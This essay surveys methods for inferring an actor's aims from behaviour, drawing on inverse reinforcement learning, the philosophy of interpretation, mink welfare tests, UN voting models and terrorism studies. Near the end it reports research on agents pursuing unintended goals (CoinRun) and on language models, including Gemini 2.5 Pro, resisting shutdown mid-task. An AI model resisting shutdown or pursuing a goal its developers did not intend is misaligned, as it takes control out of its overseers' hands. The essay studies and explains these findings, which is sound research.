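The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which the actor makes mistakes, but makes them less often the more they set back its objectives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the case for it over maximum margin methods, which assume the demonstrator's behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the observer's list of relevant features always leaves out something the demonstrator cared about.

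Noisily rational models treat mistakes as random, but people's mistakes aren't. If the chess player falls for the same trap in every game, an observer using such a model will infer that he likes the trap. A poor fit won't reveal the error, because the model can fit almost any policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the observer still gets a well-defined answer, but it may not be the actor's real reward.

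A recent refinement lets the actor be more rational about some things than others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from a person who may attend to some features of a task and neglect the rest. The robot asks for further demonstrations that concentrate on the neglected features. It then fits a single reward function to both sets of demonstrations, with a separate rationality level for each feature in each set. The robot therefore need not conclude that a person who was careless about a feature in the original demonstrations doesn't value it.

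### Adding particular biases, or learning them

Observers can also build known biases into the planner, as Evans and colleagues did with the hyperbolic discounter who stopped for doughnuts. Other researchers have modelled attitudes to risk and limits on how far ahead people plan. The evidence for each bias comes from separate experiments, so the observer isn't inventing it to protect a favoured conclusion.

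*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers who attend to only part of the scene. The method reliably recovered the attention biases of simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. But the simulated drivers had exactly the kind of bias the method was designed to detect, and the researchers gave the method the drivers' reward function. An observer of real drivers would also have to infer what they wanted, and the drivers might have biases the method doesn't model.

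Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to avoid the list by learning the planner from data. If the observer knows what the actor wants in some tasks, a program can learn how the actor turns those wants into behaviour. The observer can then use the learned planner to infer what the actor wants in other tasks. For example, the observer might study the chess player in tournaments with a large cash prize, then apply what it learned to his friendly games. Another version starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner until it fits the actor's behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that the study found significant practical difficulties. Both versions assume that the actor reasons in the same way across tasks. The first also requires somebody to know the actor's objective in a few of them, while the second instead assumes that the actor is close to optimal.

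### Principles from the philosophy of interpretation

The philosopher Donald Davidson considered a similar problem in translation, where an interpreter knows neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's words mean. If a foreigner utters the same sentence whenever it rains, we can infer that he is probably talking about rain only if we assume he can tell when it is raining. Under Davidson's principle of *charity*, the interpreter should therefore treat others as mostly consistent, and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

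In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a principle of *humanity* instead. The interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that are related to each other and to the world in much the same way as the interpreter's own. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. A man in plain view, who isn't a philosopher, is drinking water from a martini glass. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out of sight in the garden. An interpreter following the principle of charity would take Paul to mean the man in the garden, since that makes his remark true. One following the principle of humanity would take him to mean the water drinker, because anyone in Paul's place would have made the same mistake.

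In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asks what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. This principle alone would let us interpret a losing chess player as wanting only to make exactly the moves he makes. But Lewis also requires that Karl have roughly our basic values and ways of learning, and that his different life history explain how his attitudes differ from ours. This rules out that interpretation, because no ordinary life gives someone a basic desire to play a particular list of losing moves.

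Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* aims only to predict behaviour. The observer treats the actor as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose games of Go are easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its physics. However, every pair in the table above predicts the chess player equally well, so an observer who wants to help him needs more than accurate predictions.

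### When the actor is not human

The principle of humanity and Lewis's version of charity are careful forms of projection. They rely most on the actor resembling the observer, so they are the least safe with an unfamiliar actor. They may still work for a foreign government, whose members are at least human, though a cabinet doesn't reason like one person. An AI system has no biology or upbringing in common with the observer to support them. Davidson's version of charity can still apply in part, since an actor that keeps getting what it seems to want must be right about much of its surroundings.

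Biases found in human experiments don't necessarily apply to other actors either. An observer who looked only for those biases in a language model would miss its tendency to pick whichever option comes first. For animals, one could treat apparent errors as efficient uses of a limited brain in the environment where the species evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this idea for people and object that it equates our goals with evolution's, which is certainly wrong. Their objection may be weaker for an animal such as a worm.

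Noisy rationality assumes only that an actor makes worse mistakes less often, which could be true of almost anything that pursues a goal. Learning the planner may suit AI systems best, because researchers can run the same system on thousands of tasks and tell it what to aim for. But they would have to check that the system adopts that aim.

### What a wrong assumption does to the answer

No planner will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the observer assumes that the actor is perfectly optimal, no error is harmless. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the best policies, as long as the actor takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Evans and colleagues' doughnut buyer fails this condition because she gives in to temptation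 two times out of three. To recover the actor's full ranking of policies, the observer can be wrong only about how random the actor is. That error multiplies all the rewards by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose an armed group can go straight into battle, for a reward of 0, or spend a season training, for a reward of −8.5 that season and 10 the next. The group's discount factor is 0.9, so training is worth 0.9 × 10 − 8.5 = 0.5. If the group is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it trains 62% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 looks for rewards that would explain the 62% under that assumption.

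| Rewards | Training season | Season after | Trains, if the discount factor is 0.8 | Trains, if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's real rewards | −8.5 | 10 | 38% | 62% |
| A milder hardship | −7.5 | 10 | 62% | 82% |
| A love of training | 8.5 | −10 | 62% | 38% |

Here the observer rejects the true objective because it expects a group with those rewards to train only 38% of the time. If the observer's assumptions were right, the true objective would always be among those that fit. One of the remaining explanations is that the group enjoys training and suffers for it afterwards. A patient adviser trying to serve that objective would tell the group not to train.

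*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct objective, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would lead to one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, about 0.5 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they rank all policies in opposite ways. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. A smaller error can distort the observer's predictions just as much if the rewards are larger. With an assumed discount factor of 0.89, a hardship of 89.5 followed by a gain of 100 would again make the observer expect the group to train 38% of the time, when it actually trains 62% of the time.

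The same result holds when the observer is wrong about the environment. Suppose a group's attacks succeed 60% of the time, and it values success at 5 and failure at 0, so an attack is worth 3 to it. An observer who puts the success rate at 50% would estimate that the attack is worth 2.5 to the group, and would again reject the true objective. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that a mistake about which options the actor had can be catastrophic.

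Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. An actor with a very slight preference for one option might choose it 50.1% of the time, and an actor with the opposite preference 49.9%, so a tiny error in the record can make one look like the other. Ruling out small rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a reward function can be large in ways that don't affect behaviour, as potential shaping shows, and still contain only a slight preference between policies.

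These theorems concern the worst case, in which almost any reward function is allowed, including very odd ones. If the observer of the armed group knew that the season after training was worth exactly 10, only the milder hardship would fit, and the error would be a single point. Such prior knowledge can make the inference fairly safe if it is true. Experiments are also somewhat encouraging. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong planners can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the planner improves.

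### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) applied the joint approach to three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games against a scripted partner and knew the rule its partner followed. In a public goods game, giving tokens raised the players' combined earnings but cost the giver. In a collective-risk game, the players could lose much of their money if they jointly gave too little. In the third game, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Games lasted one to five rounds, and choices also affected an environmental score that paid no money.

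The researchers assumed that a model cares about its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and the environment, and they estimated a weight for each. At the same time they estimated five features of how it decides:

- how closely its choices follow the values it should assign to them
- how much it discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- whether it tends to repeat its last action
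- how often it picks at random

A small contribution could result from indifference to the partner or from short-sightedness, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to weigh combinations of preferences and habits. Their prior favoured nearly rational play, so they inferred less rational play only when the choices gave evidence of it.

They then compared this with estimating preferences alone, assuming that the model plans perfectly and almost never errs. The preferences-only version was worse on most measures at predicting choices it had not been fitted to, including how often it named the right action. Part of this gap was expected, because a method that allows almost no errors gives a tiny probability to any choice it doesn't predict, and its score drops sharply each time one occurs. The comparison therefore shows that allowing for imperfection helps, but not how much it helps to include specific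 habits, such as short-sightedness, as well as random errors.

As a more demanding test, the researchers used the preferences and habits fitted in one game to predict choices in another. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. Preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tasks, ten of them established tests and five designed for the study, gave less accurate predictions. On those tasks, models without special instructions valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. The gap remained in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

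The researchers could also partly check their estimates against known aims, because they had instructed the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but some were far off. For models told to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully when a resource was at stake, or the assumed utility function and habits may have described that game badly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't establish a unique way to separate them. They got definite answers because they limited the models to a few possible motives and kinds of mistake.

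## Observing the actor where rival objectives predict different actions

An observer who has narrowed an actor's objective to a few possibilities can often tell which is right by watching the actor in a situation where the candidates predict different actions. The observer can create that situation or wait for it to occur.

The government's four possible motives all predicted that it would expel the inspectors, but they predict different answers when other states ask it to let the inspectors back in.

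| Objective | Inspectors offer to skip the sacred site | The neighbours disarm | Inspectors offer to come in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a weapon | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hide weakness | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Show defiance at home | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Obey a religious duty | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

A government that accepts only the first offer probably acted from religious duty. But a government building the weapon under the shrine would also accept that offer, so the analyst needs to check each prediction against the details. Refusing every offer fits the weapon hypothesis, but it also fits any motive the analyst forgot to list. The government may also have guessed the purpose of the offers and chosen its answers to mislead.

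### How far a test moves the odds

By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two objectives by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the act under one objective divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the observer learns nothing about which objective the actor has. The armed group that marched from the hills to the town 80% of the time would have marched just as often whether it acted from duty or as an investment, so an observer could not tell the two motives apart by watching any number of ordinary seasons.

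Now suppose a treaty will disband the group at the end of the season. The probability that it marches is still 0.80 if it acts from duty, but only about 0.35 if it marches as an investment, because the group has no future to benefit from. If the group marches, the odds of duty against investment rise by a factor of 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3. If it stays, they fall by a factor of 0.65/0.20, or 3.25.

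To compare tests in advance, the observer needs the expected change in the odds. Because successive ratios multiply, it is easier to average their logarithms. In base 2, the unit is one doubling of the odds, so a march is worth 1.19 doublings towards duty and staying is worth 1.70 towards investment. The expected change is then

- 0.80 × 1.19 − 0.20 × 1.70 = 0.61 doublings towards duty, if duty is the real motive
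- 0.65 × 1.70 − 0.35 × 1.19 = 0.69 doublings towards investment, if investment is.

Going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes 6.6 doublings, so the observer would have to watch ten or eleven such groups, all with the same motive. The test is far worse at separating investment from the third motive, caring only about place, under which the group marches half the time. Each group is then expected to shift the odds by only about 0.07 doublings, so the observer would need roughly a hundred groups.

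These figures are only as reliable as the behavioural model behind them. If discipline collapses once fighters hear of the treaty, a group that had always marched out of duty might stay in the hills, and the observer would wrongly count this as evidence of investment.

### Which ambiguities a new setting removes

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that new environments can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can. They call the second kind *representational*. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two lists differ only in their units and starting point. Amin and Singh consider this difference superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Experiments also can't rule out that the actor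 is indifferent between all states, because any behaviour is consistent with indifference.

*Experimental* ambiguity arises when two objectives predict the same actions in the environments the observer has seen but different actions in another. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest route to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest route. Moving the walls can show whether y is rewarding. If the agent then heads for y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, the observer also learns something about how rewarding each square is.

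Amin and Singh prove that an observer who could make any action lead to any state would need few experiments to measure an actor's rewards. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the actor choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the actor then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. If it accepts a 70% chance of the best state but refuses a 60% chance, its present state is worth between 0.6 and 0.7, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The observer can halve the range each round by adjusting the odds, so ten rounds locate every reward to within a thousandth. The result assumes that the actor never errs and that the observer sees what it would do in every state.

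Real experimenters have less power. In a simulation by Amin and Singh, the observer could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The observer chose each new maze to guarantee ruling out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the error never fell below 5.

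For a noisily optimal actor, two settings can be enough. In one setting, the policy left the observer with a free number for every state, the value function *v*. A second setting gives another formula for the same reward, and the two must agree for every state and action:

λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s) = λ log π̃(a|s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] + ṽ(s).

The symbols with a tilde belong to the second setting. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are n × k equations and only 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from two settings with different discount factors, or with sufficiently different effects of the actions, provided that the equations leave nothing else undetermined. They show that a difference in discount factor always suffices when actions have linear effects and rewards are quadratic.

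Before the treaty, the armed group's preference for marching was log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. If it marches at the 35% rate in its last season, its preference is then log(0.35/0.65), or −0.62. The difference of about 2 must come from the prospect of being in the town next season. Because the group counted next season at half weight, being in the town was worth about 4 more to it than being in the hills, which is the figure for the investment motive.

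Sometimes the equations have no solution, which means that no single reward explains both policies. The observer then knows that some assumption is wrong, perhaps the assumption that the actor's objective stayed the same. The observer could not have learned this from data in one setting.

The two settings have to differ a lot, or small errors in the observed policies become large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues used discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 in their simulation, and few real actors with the same aims differ that much in patience. Their theorem also assumes that an action's reward doesn't depend on where the action leads. If it can, moving the actor to different environments will never reveal a hardship and compensation added by potential shaping, though changing the actor's patience could.

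### What mink will pay for

Animals can't report their aims, so biologists have to infer them from tests of this kind. Wild mink swim and dive for prey, but mink on fur farms live in wire cages without pools. Defenders of the farms point out that the animals are healthy and breed well. Vinke (2001), in *Some comments on the review of Nimon and Broom*, asked of captive-bred mink, "Can they miss what they do not know?" Watching a caged mink does little to answer this, because it can't swim whether or not it wants to.

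Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, let the animals act on such a want. Their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes 16 farm-raised mink, each with a cage and seven extra compartments. One compartment held a shallow pool, and others held a second nest, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, or unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones. The last was empty, to show how much the mink valued space alone. The researchers weighted the entrance doors so that a mink had to push harder to get in.

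*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Union, reports that the heaviest door the mink would push averaged 2,062 grams for food, 2,000 for the pool, 1,312 for the tunnel and 1,281 for the toys. The heaviest door is a better measure here than time spent, because mink facing a heavy door came less often but stayed longer. The researchers also shut the mink out of some compartments for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but did not rise when the mink lost the second nest or the empty compartment.

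The mink had grown up without pools and still worked hard for one, which is evidence against the idea that breeding had removed the desire. This result doesn't fully answer Vinke, because the experiment had introduced the mink to the pool. Nielsen and colleagues describe another study in which mink that grew up with a water bowl and then lost it showed more abnormal repetitive behaviour than mink that never had one. An experimenter who offers an animal something new may therefore create some of the desire that the test measures.

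The doors also don't show whether the mink wanted the water for swimming, exercise or exploration. In a later experiment, mink pressed a lever for two minutes with either a small pool or a running wheel. They worked equally hard for both, and free use of one did not reduce their work for the other, so exercise is probably not the whole attraction. If mink want to swim, they should lose interest when the water freezes, but if they want to explore, they may find ice more interesting. In one study, mink used the water in less than 1% of observations in summer and autumn, and in 9.5% when it was partly frozen. This is suggestive, but the mink were also older and colder by then. Nielsen and colleagues think exploration matters more than swimming, although they say it is unclear which of these behaviours mink specifically need.

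### The agent that ran past the coin

Engineers choose the reward they train an AI agent on, but the agent may learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent's success was therefore consistent with an objective of getting the coin, reaching the wall or moving right.

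When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so "move right" predicted its behaviour better than "reach the wall". But the agent's *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just before the wall. An observer who inferred the objective from those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

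Counting coins would have been misleading because, as Langosco and colleagues note, even an agent that ignores coins will run into some by accident. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. Suppose an agent seeking coins would collect 95% of them, and an agent ignoring them 55%. Each coin collected then multiplies the odds that the agent seeks coins by only 1.7, while each coin missed divides them by 9.

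An agent can also miss the coin because it dies or gets stuck, which reveals little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a rule with no goal. In a small grid test, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting point changed. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires low reward in the new setting, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low".

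The coin agent remains the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it. Researchers have since concentrated on prevention. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

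In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why training can fail to correct a wrong goal when few levels distinguish it from the intended one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and only one training level in a thousand separates the two goals, an agent pursuing the wrong one loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score may leave that goal in place. They use an adversary to search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the highest reward it could have received. In their experiments, this worked better than standard training but did not always succeed. An observer could run a similar search for levels where two candidate objectives predict the most different actions.

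With a language model, changing the situation can be as simple as changing the prompt. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown in the middle of a task. The model might have been trying to preserve itself or just to finish the task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. This is good evidence against a survival drive that overrides instructions in that setting, but a weaker drive that gives way to instructions would predict the same result. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports a result that neither motive obviously predicts. In over 100,000 trials on 13 models, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, than when it was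 in the user's message.

### Actors that nobody can experiment on

Events sometimes change a foreign state's circumstances in ways an analyst can't. Social scientists call such an event a *natural experiment* if the change happens for reasons unrelated to the actor's aims. A flood that closes the armed group's road is one example, and a banking crisis abroad that ends a foreign patron's payments to the group could be another. If the payments stop, fighters who held the town for money should leave, and fighters who wanted the town itself should try to stay.

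The inference works only if the crisis changed the group's constraints and nothing else that matters. Losing the patron might also convince the fighters that they will lose the war, and so lead them to abandon a town they still want. An analyst can partly check this by looking at a neighbouring group that faces the same enemy but never took the patron's money. If that group leaves too, pay is probably not the explanation.

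Historian Zachary Shore's *A Sense of the Enemy* (2014) advises leaders to study breaks in an adversary's pattern. During routine periods, many motives can produce the same conduct. A shock forces the adversary to choose between aims it could previously pursue together, and the choice is especially informative if it requires a large sacrifice. One of Shore's cases is the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under General Dyer fired on an unarmed crowd. In Shore's account, Gandhi learned from the reaction in Britain that its leaders would not rule India by such methods, which made non-violent resistance look promising.

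The reaction was mixed, however: the House of Commons backed the government's decision to remove Dyer, but the House of Lords voted in his favour, and a newspaper raised about £26,000 for him. An observer who focused on the Lords and the fund could have drawn the opposite conclusion about Britain. The Commons vote looks more revealing partly because we know what happened later.

Breaks are also rare, and one is seldom decisive. If a state's response to a crisis is three times as likely under one objective as under another, an analyst who began at even odds should be only 75% confident in the first. A historian looking back can choose from many surprising events. If there were ten, and each was equally likely to point to either of two objectives by chance, at least one would point to the right objective 1,023 times out of 1,024. A historian who knew the answer could present that event as the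 clue everybody missed. Analysts can guard against this by writing down, before the next crisis, which events they would count as a break and what they would expect the adversary to do under each objective.

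## Reading the aims of states, parties and armed groups from their record

Crises that reveal an actor's aims are rare, so people who study politics mostly work from the ordinary record: the policies a government adopts, the votes it casts, the demands an armed group makes and the targets it attacks. Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, warns that such acts depend on what the actor wants and on what it thinks it can get. He calls an actor's ranking of possible outcomes its *preferences*, and insists on keeping them separate from its strategy.

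Frieden gives the example of a firm that wants protection from foreign competitors. Its first choice is a quota, which limits the quantity of imports, and its second is a tariff, which taxes them. The government would prefer free trade. It mildly dislikes tariffs and strongly dislikes quotas, but it also dislikes turning a constituent down, so it will grant a tariff on request but refuse a quota. The firm knows this, so it asks for a tariff and gets one. Anyone who infers the two sides' aims from their conduct alone will wrongly conclude that both like tariffs best.

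The quota is only a means to profit. Frieden accepts that a preference in one analysis can be a strategy in another, and asks only that the analyst keep the ranking fixed within each analysis.

Scholars have also confused states' strategies with their objectives. Many realists, who explain world politics by the competition between states with no authority above them, wrote that states maximise power. Taken literally, this means that a state would give up anything else it values for a little more power. Frieden doubts that most realists mean this, because they also argue that competition forces states to seek power. In that case power is a strategy, and the realists have not said what the objective is. The difference matters to a neighbour, because a state that arms out of fear may stop when the threat goes away, while a state that wants power for its own sake will not.

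### Assuming, observing and deducing

Economists usually assume that firms want profit, and explain differences in what firms do by differences in their markets. Frieden thinks this approach works badly for states, because scholars don't agree on what states want and because states have policies on everything from fisheries to religion. Assuming an objective is safest in a narrow setting such as debt, where a government that owes money presumably wants to repay as little as possible. In broader settings, an analyst who assumes the wrong objective can usually find some way in which the state's conduct serves it.

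An analyst who instead infers a state's aims from what it does and says may repeat the tariff mistake. German leaders made many peace offers before the Second World War, and a scholar who took them at face value would conclude that Germany wanted peace. A government that wants to compromise over a border may talk tough to get better terms. Analysts who rely on observation can also end up arguing in a circle. If their only evidence that the United States wants free trade is its bargaining position towards Japan, they can't then use that desire to explain the position.

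Frieden favours deducing preferences from a theory that ties them to something easier to measure. On one very simple theory, firms want more protection as their profits fall, so an analyst can predict a firm's views on trade from its accounts. The prediction can be no more reliable than the theory, though, and respectable theories disagree. The Stolper–Samuelson theory implies that in a country rich in capital and short of labour, workers gain from protection whatever their industry, so a welder at an aircraft exporter there should want tariffs. The Ricardo–Viner approach implies that workers side with their industry, so the same welder should want free trade. O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why Did They Do That?*, adds that deduction isn't really separate from assumption, because the theory has to start from a motive such as profit. An analyst can't be more certain of the deduced preference than of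 that motive.

### Placing voters on a line

Parliaments and the United Nations leave long records of votes, from which political scientists estimate each voter's *ideal point*, the policy it would choose if it could have any policy at all. The standard *spatial model* treats policies as points on a line. Suppose a bill would move policy from *n* to *y*, where *y* is larger, and a voter with ideal point *x* dislikes outcomes in proportion to their squared distance from *x*. The voter says yes if

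(x − y)² < (x − n)², which simplifies to x > (y + n) / 2.

The point halfway between the two outcomes is the *cutting point*. If the tax rate is 20% and a bill would raise it to 30%, the cutting point is 25%. A member who wants a rate of 26% votes yes and a member who wants 24% votes no. Each vote therefore shows only whether the member's preferred rate is above or below 25%.

Several votes together show more. Four members vote on three bills:

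| Member | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dov | No | Yes | No |

If nobody errs, each bill divides the line at one place, with all the yes votes on one side. Bill 1 separates Ana from everyone else, so she must be at one end. Bill 3 likewise puts Dov at the other end. Bill 2 puts Ben next to Ana, and Cara next to Dov. The order is therefore Ana, Ben, Cara, Dov.

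The order could equally be Dov, Cara, Ben, Ana, because the table doesn't show which end is the left. The observer has to learn that from another source, perhaps Ana's campaign leaflets. The table doesn't show distances either. Positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 fit the votes, with cutting points at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, but so do positions of 1, 2, 3 and 100, with the last cutting point moved to 50. Dov may be slightly more extreme than Cara or far more extreme. The positions of the bills' outcomes are also unknown, since a cutting point of 2.5 could be halfway between outcomes at 2 and 3 or at −95 and 100.

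Mistakes can be used to estimate distances, as with the armed group that sometimes stayed in the hills. If members err more often when a bill's cutting point is close to their own position, a member who supports a certain kind of bill 73% of the time is closer to the cutting point than one who supports it 88% of the time. Under the common logit assumption about errors, the second member is twice as far away. Without an assumption of this kind, the percentages show only which member is closer.

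The best-known method of this kind is NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1985 for the US Congress. It starts with a guess at the members' positions, finds the cutting points that best fit their votes, adjusts the positions to fit the cutting points, and repeats. A single dimension, which Poole and Rosenthal interpret as running from liberal to conservative, correctly classifies more than four-fifths of the votes in the history of Congress. Lopsided votes inflate this figure. If 90 members out of 100 vote yes, guessing "yes" for everybody makes only ten errors, so a fairer measure is how many of those ten the model avoids.

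Calling the dimension an ideology is an interpretation too. NOMINATE uses only the pattern of who votes with whom, and a vote against a bill doesn't show whether the objection came from the left or the right. NOMINATE's estimates made Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three of her allies on the Democratic left look like moderates because they had sometimes voted with Republicans against Democratic bills that they thought didn't go far enough.

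### Has the state moved, or the agenda?

Scholars of international relations have long wanted to measure how similar two states' foreign policies are. One early choice was Kendall's tau-b, a measure of rank correlation. In *Tau-b or Not Tau-b* (1999), Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected that correlation is not the same as similarity. They were mainly concerned with alliances, but the same problem arises with votes. Suppose two states each vote yes on nine of ten UN resolutions and abstain on one, but not the same one. They vote the same way on eight resolutions. On the other two, one votes yes and the other abstains, which is half the distance between yes and no. Yet their tau-b is −0.11, which would be read as mild opposition.

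Signorino and Ritter proposed a score called *S*, which measures distance directly:

S = 1 − 2 × (total distance / greatest possible distance).

If a yes vote is one step from an abstention and two steps from a no, the states are 2 steps apart out of a possible 20, so *S* is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This fixes the correlation problem but leaves another. Imagine two states that always take opposite sides on the Middle East and agree about everything else. In a year when two of the ten resolutions concern the Middle East, their *S* is 0.6. If six do the next year, it falls to −0.2. An analyst would report a serious rift, though neither government has changed its mind. Lake and Powell (1999), in *Strategic Choice and International Relations*, the book that contains Frieden's chapter, advise against attributing changed behaviour to changes of preference that are themselves unexplained. Here,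 the change in the agenda is enough to explain the fall in *S*.

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), by Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, separates the two kinds of change. The General Assembly often votes on the same text year after year. The paper's model keeps the cutting points of these repeated resolutions fixed, so if a state switches from no to yes on an unchanged text, the model attributes the switch to the state. It places new resolutions by comparing votes on them with votes on the repeated ones, so more resolutions about the Middle East would not by themselves move the two states apart. The model treats abstaining as a position between yes and no, and assumes that a state's ideal point this year is probably close to last year's.

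The method depends on a resolution keeping the same meaning when its text is unchanged. A state that acquires nuclear weapons may turn against a resolution on nuclear testing that it used to support, while wanting security as much as before. The model would record a change in the state's position, even though, in Frieden's terms, only its situation has changed, not its basic preferences.

Voting records also leave out issues that never reach a vote. If party leaders keep bills that would split their members off the floor, the party will look more united than it is. When leaders can end a rebel's career, members' votes mostly show what the leaders want. Some votes are also for sale. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council, as one would expect if the United States were paying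 for votes. An ideal point estimated from such votes may predict the next one quite well, as long as the payments continue.

### When the public reads the aim from the damage

An armed group's record includes the demands it makes and the targets it chooses. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) compared the stated aims of the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 with what they achieved. He accepted these stated aims as real, reasoning that a group using violence to win concessions has to make its demands known. The groups had 42 policy aims between them and achieved three, or 7%. Hezbollah drove out foreign peacekeepers and later the Israeli army from southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control of parts of Sri Lanka. The groups made limited progress on four other aims.

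The groups achieved three of their eight territorial aims but none of their 25 aims of transforming a country's political system or destroying the country. Abrahms considers the choice of target more important than the type of aim. Groups that mainly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats had 14 aims and achieved three, while groups that mainly attacked civilians had 28 and achieved none.

His explanation comes from *correspondent inference theory*, which the psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Jones found that people tend to infer an actor's objective from the effect of the act. In his example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. A bombing causes death, fear and lost freedoms, so the public concludes that the bombers wanted those things and wish to destroy its society, even if they have only ever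 asked for territory. The public has mistaken a strategy for a preference, in Frieden's terms, and so sees no point in giving them the territory.

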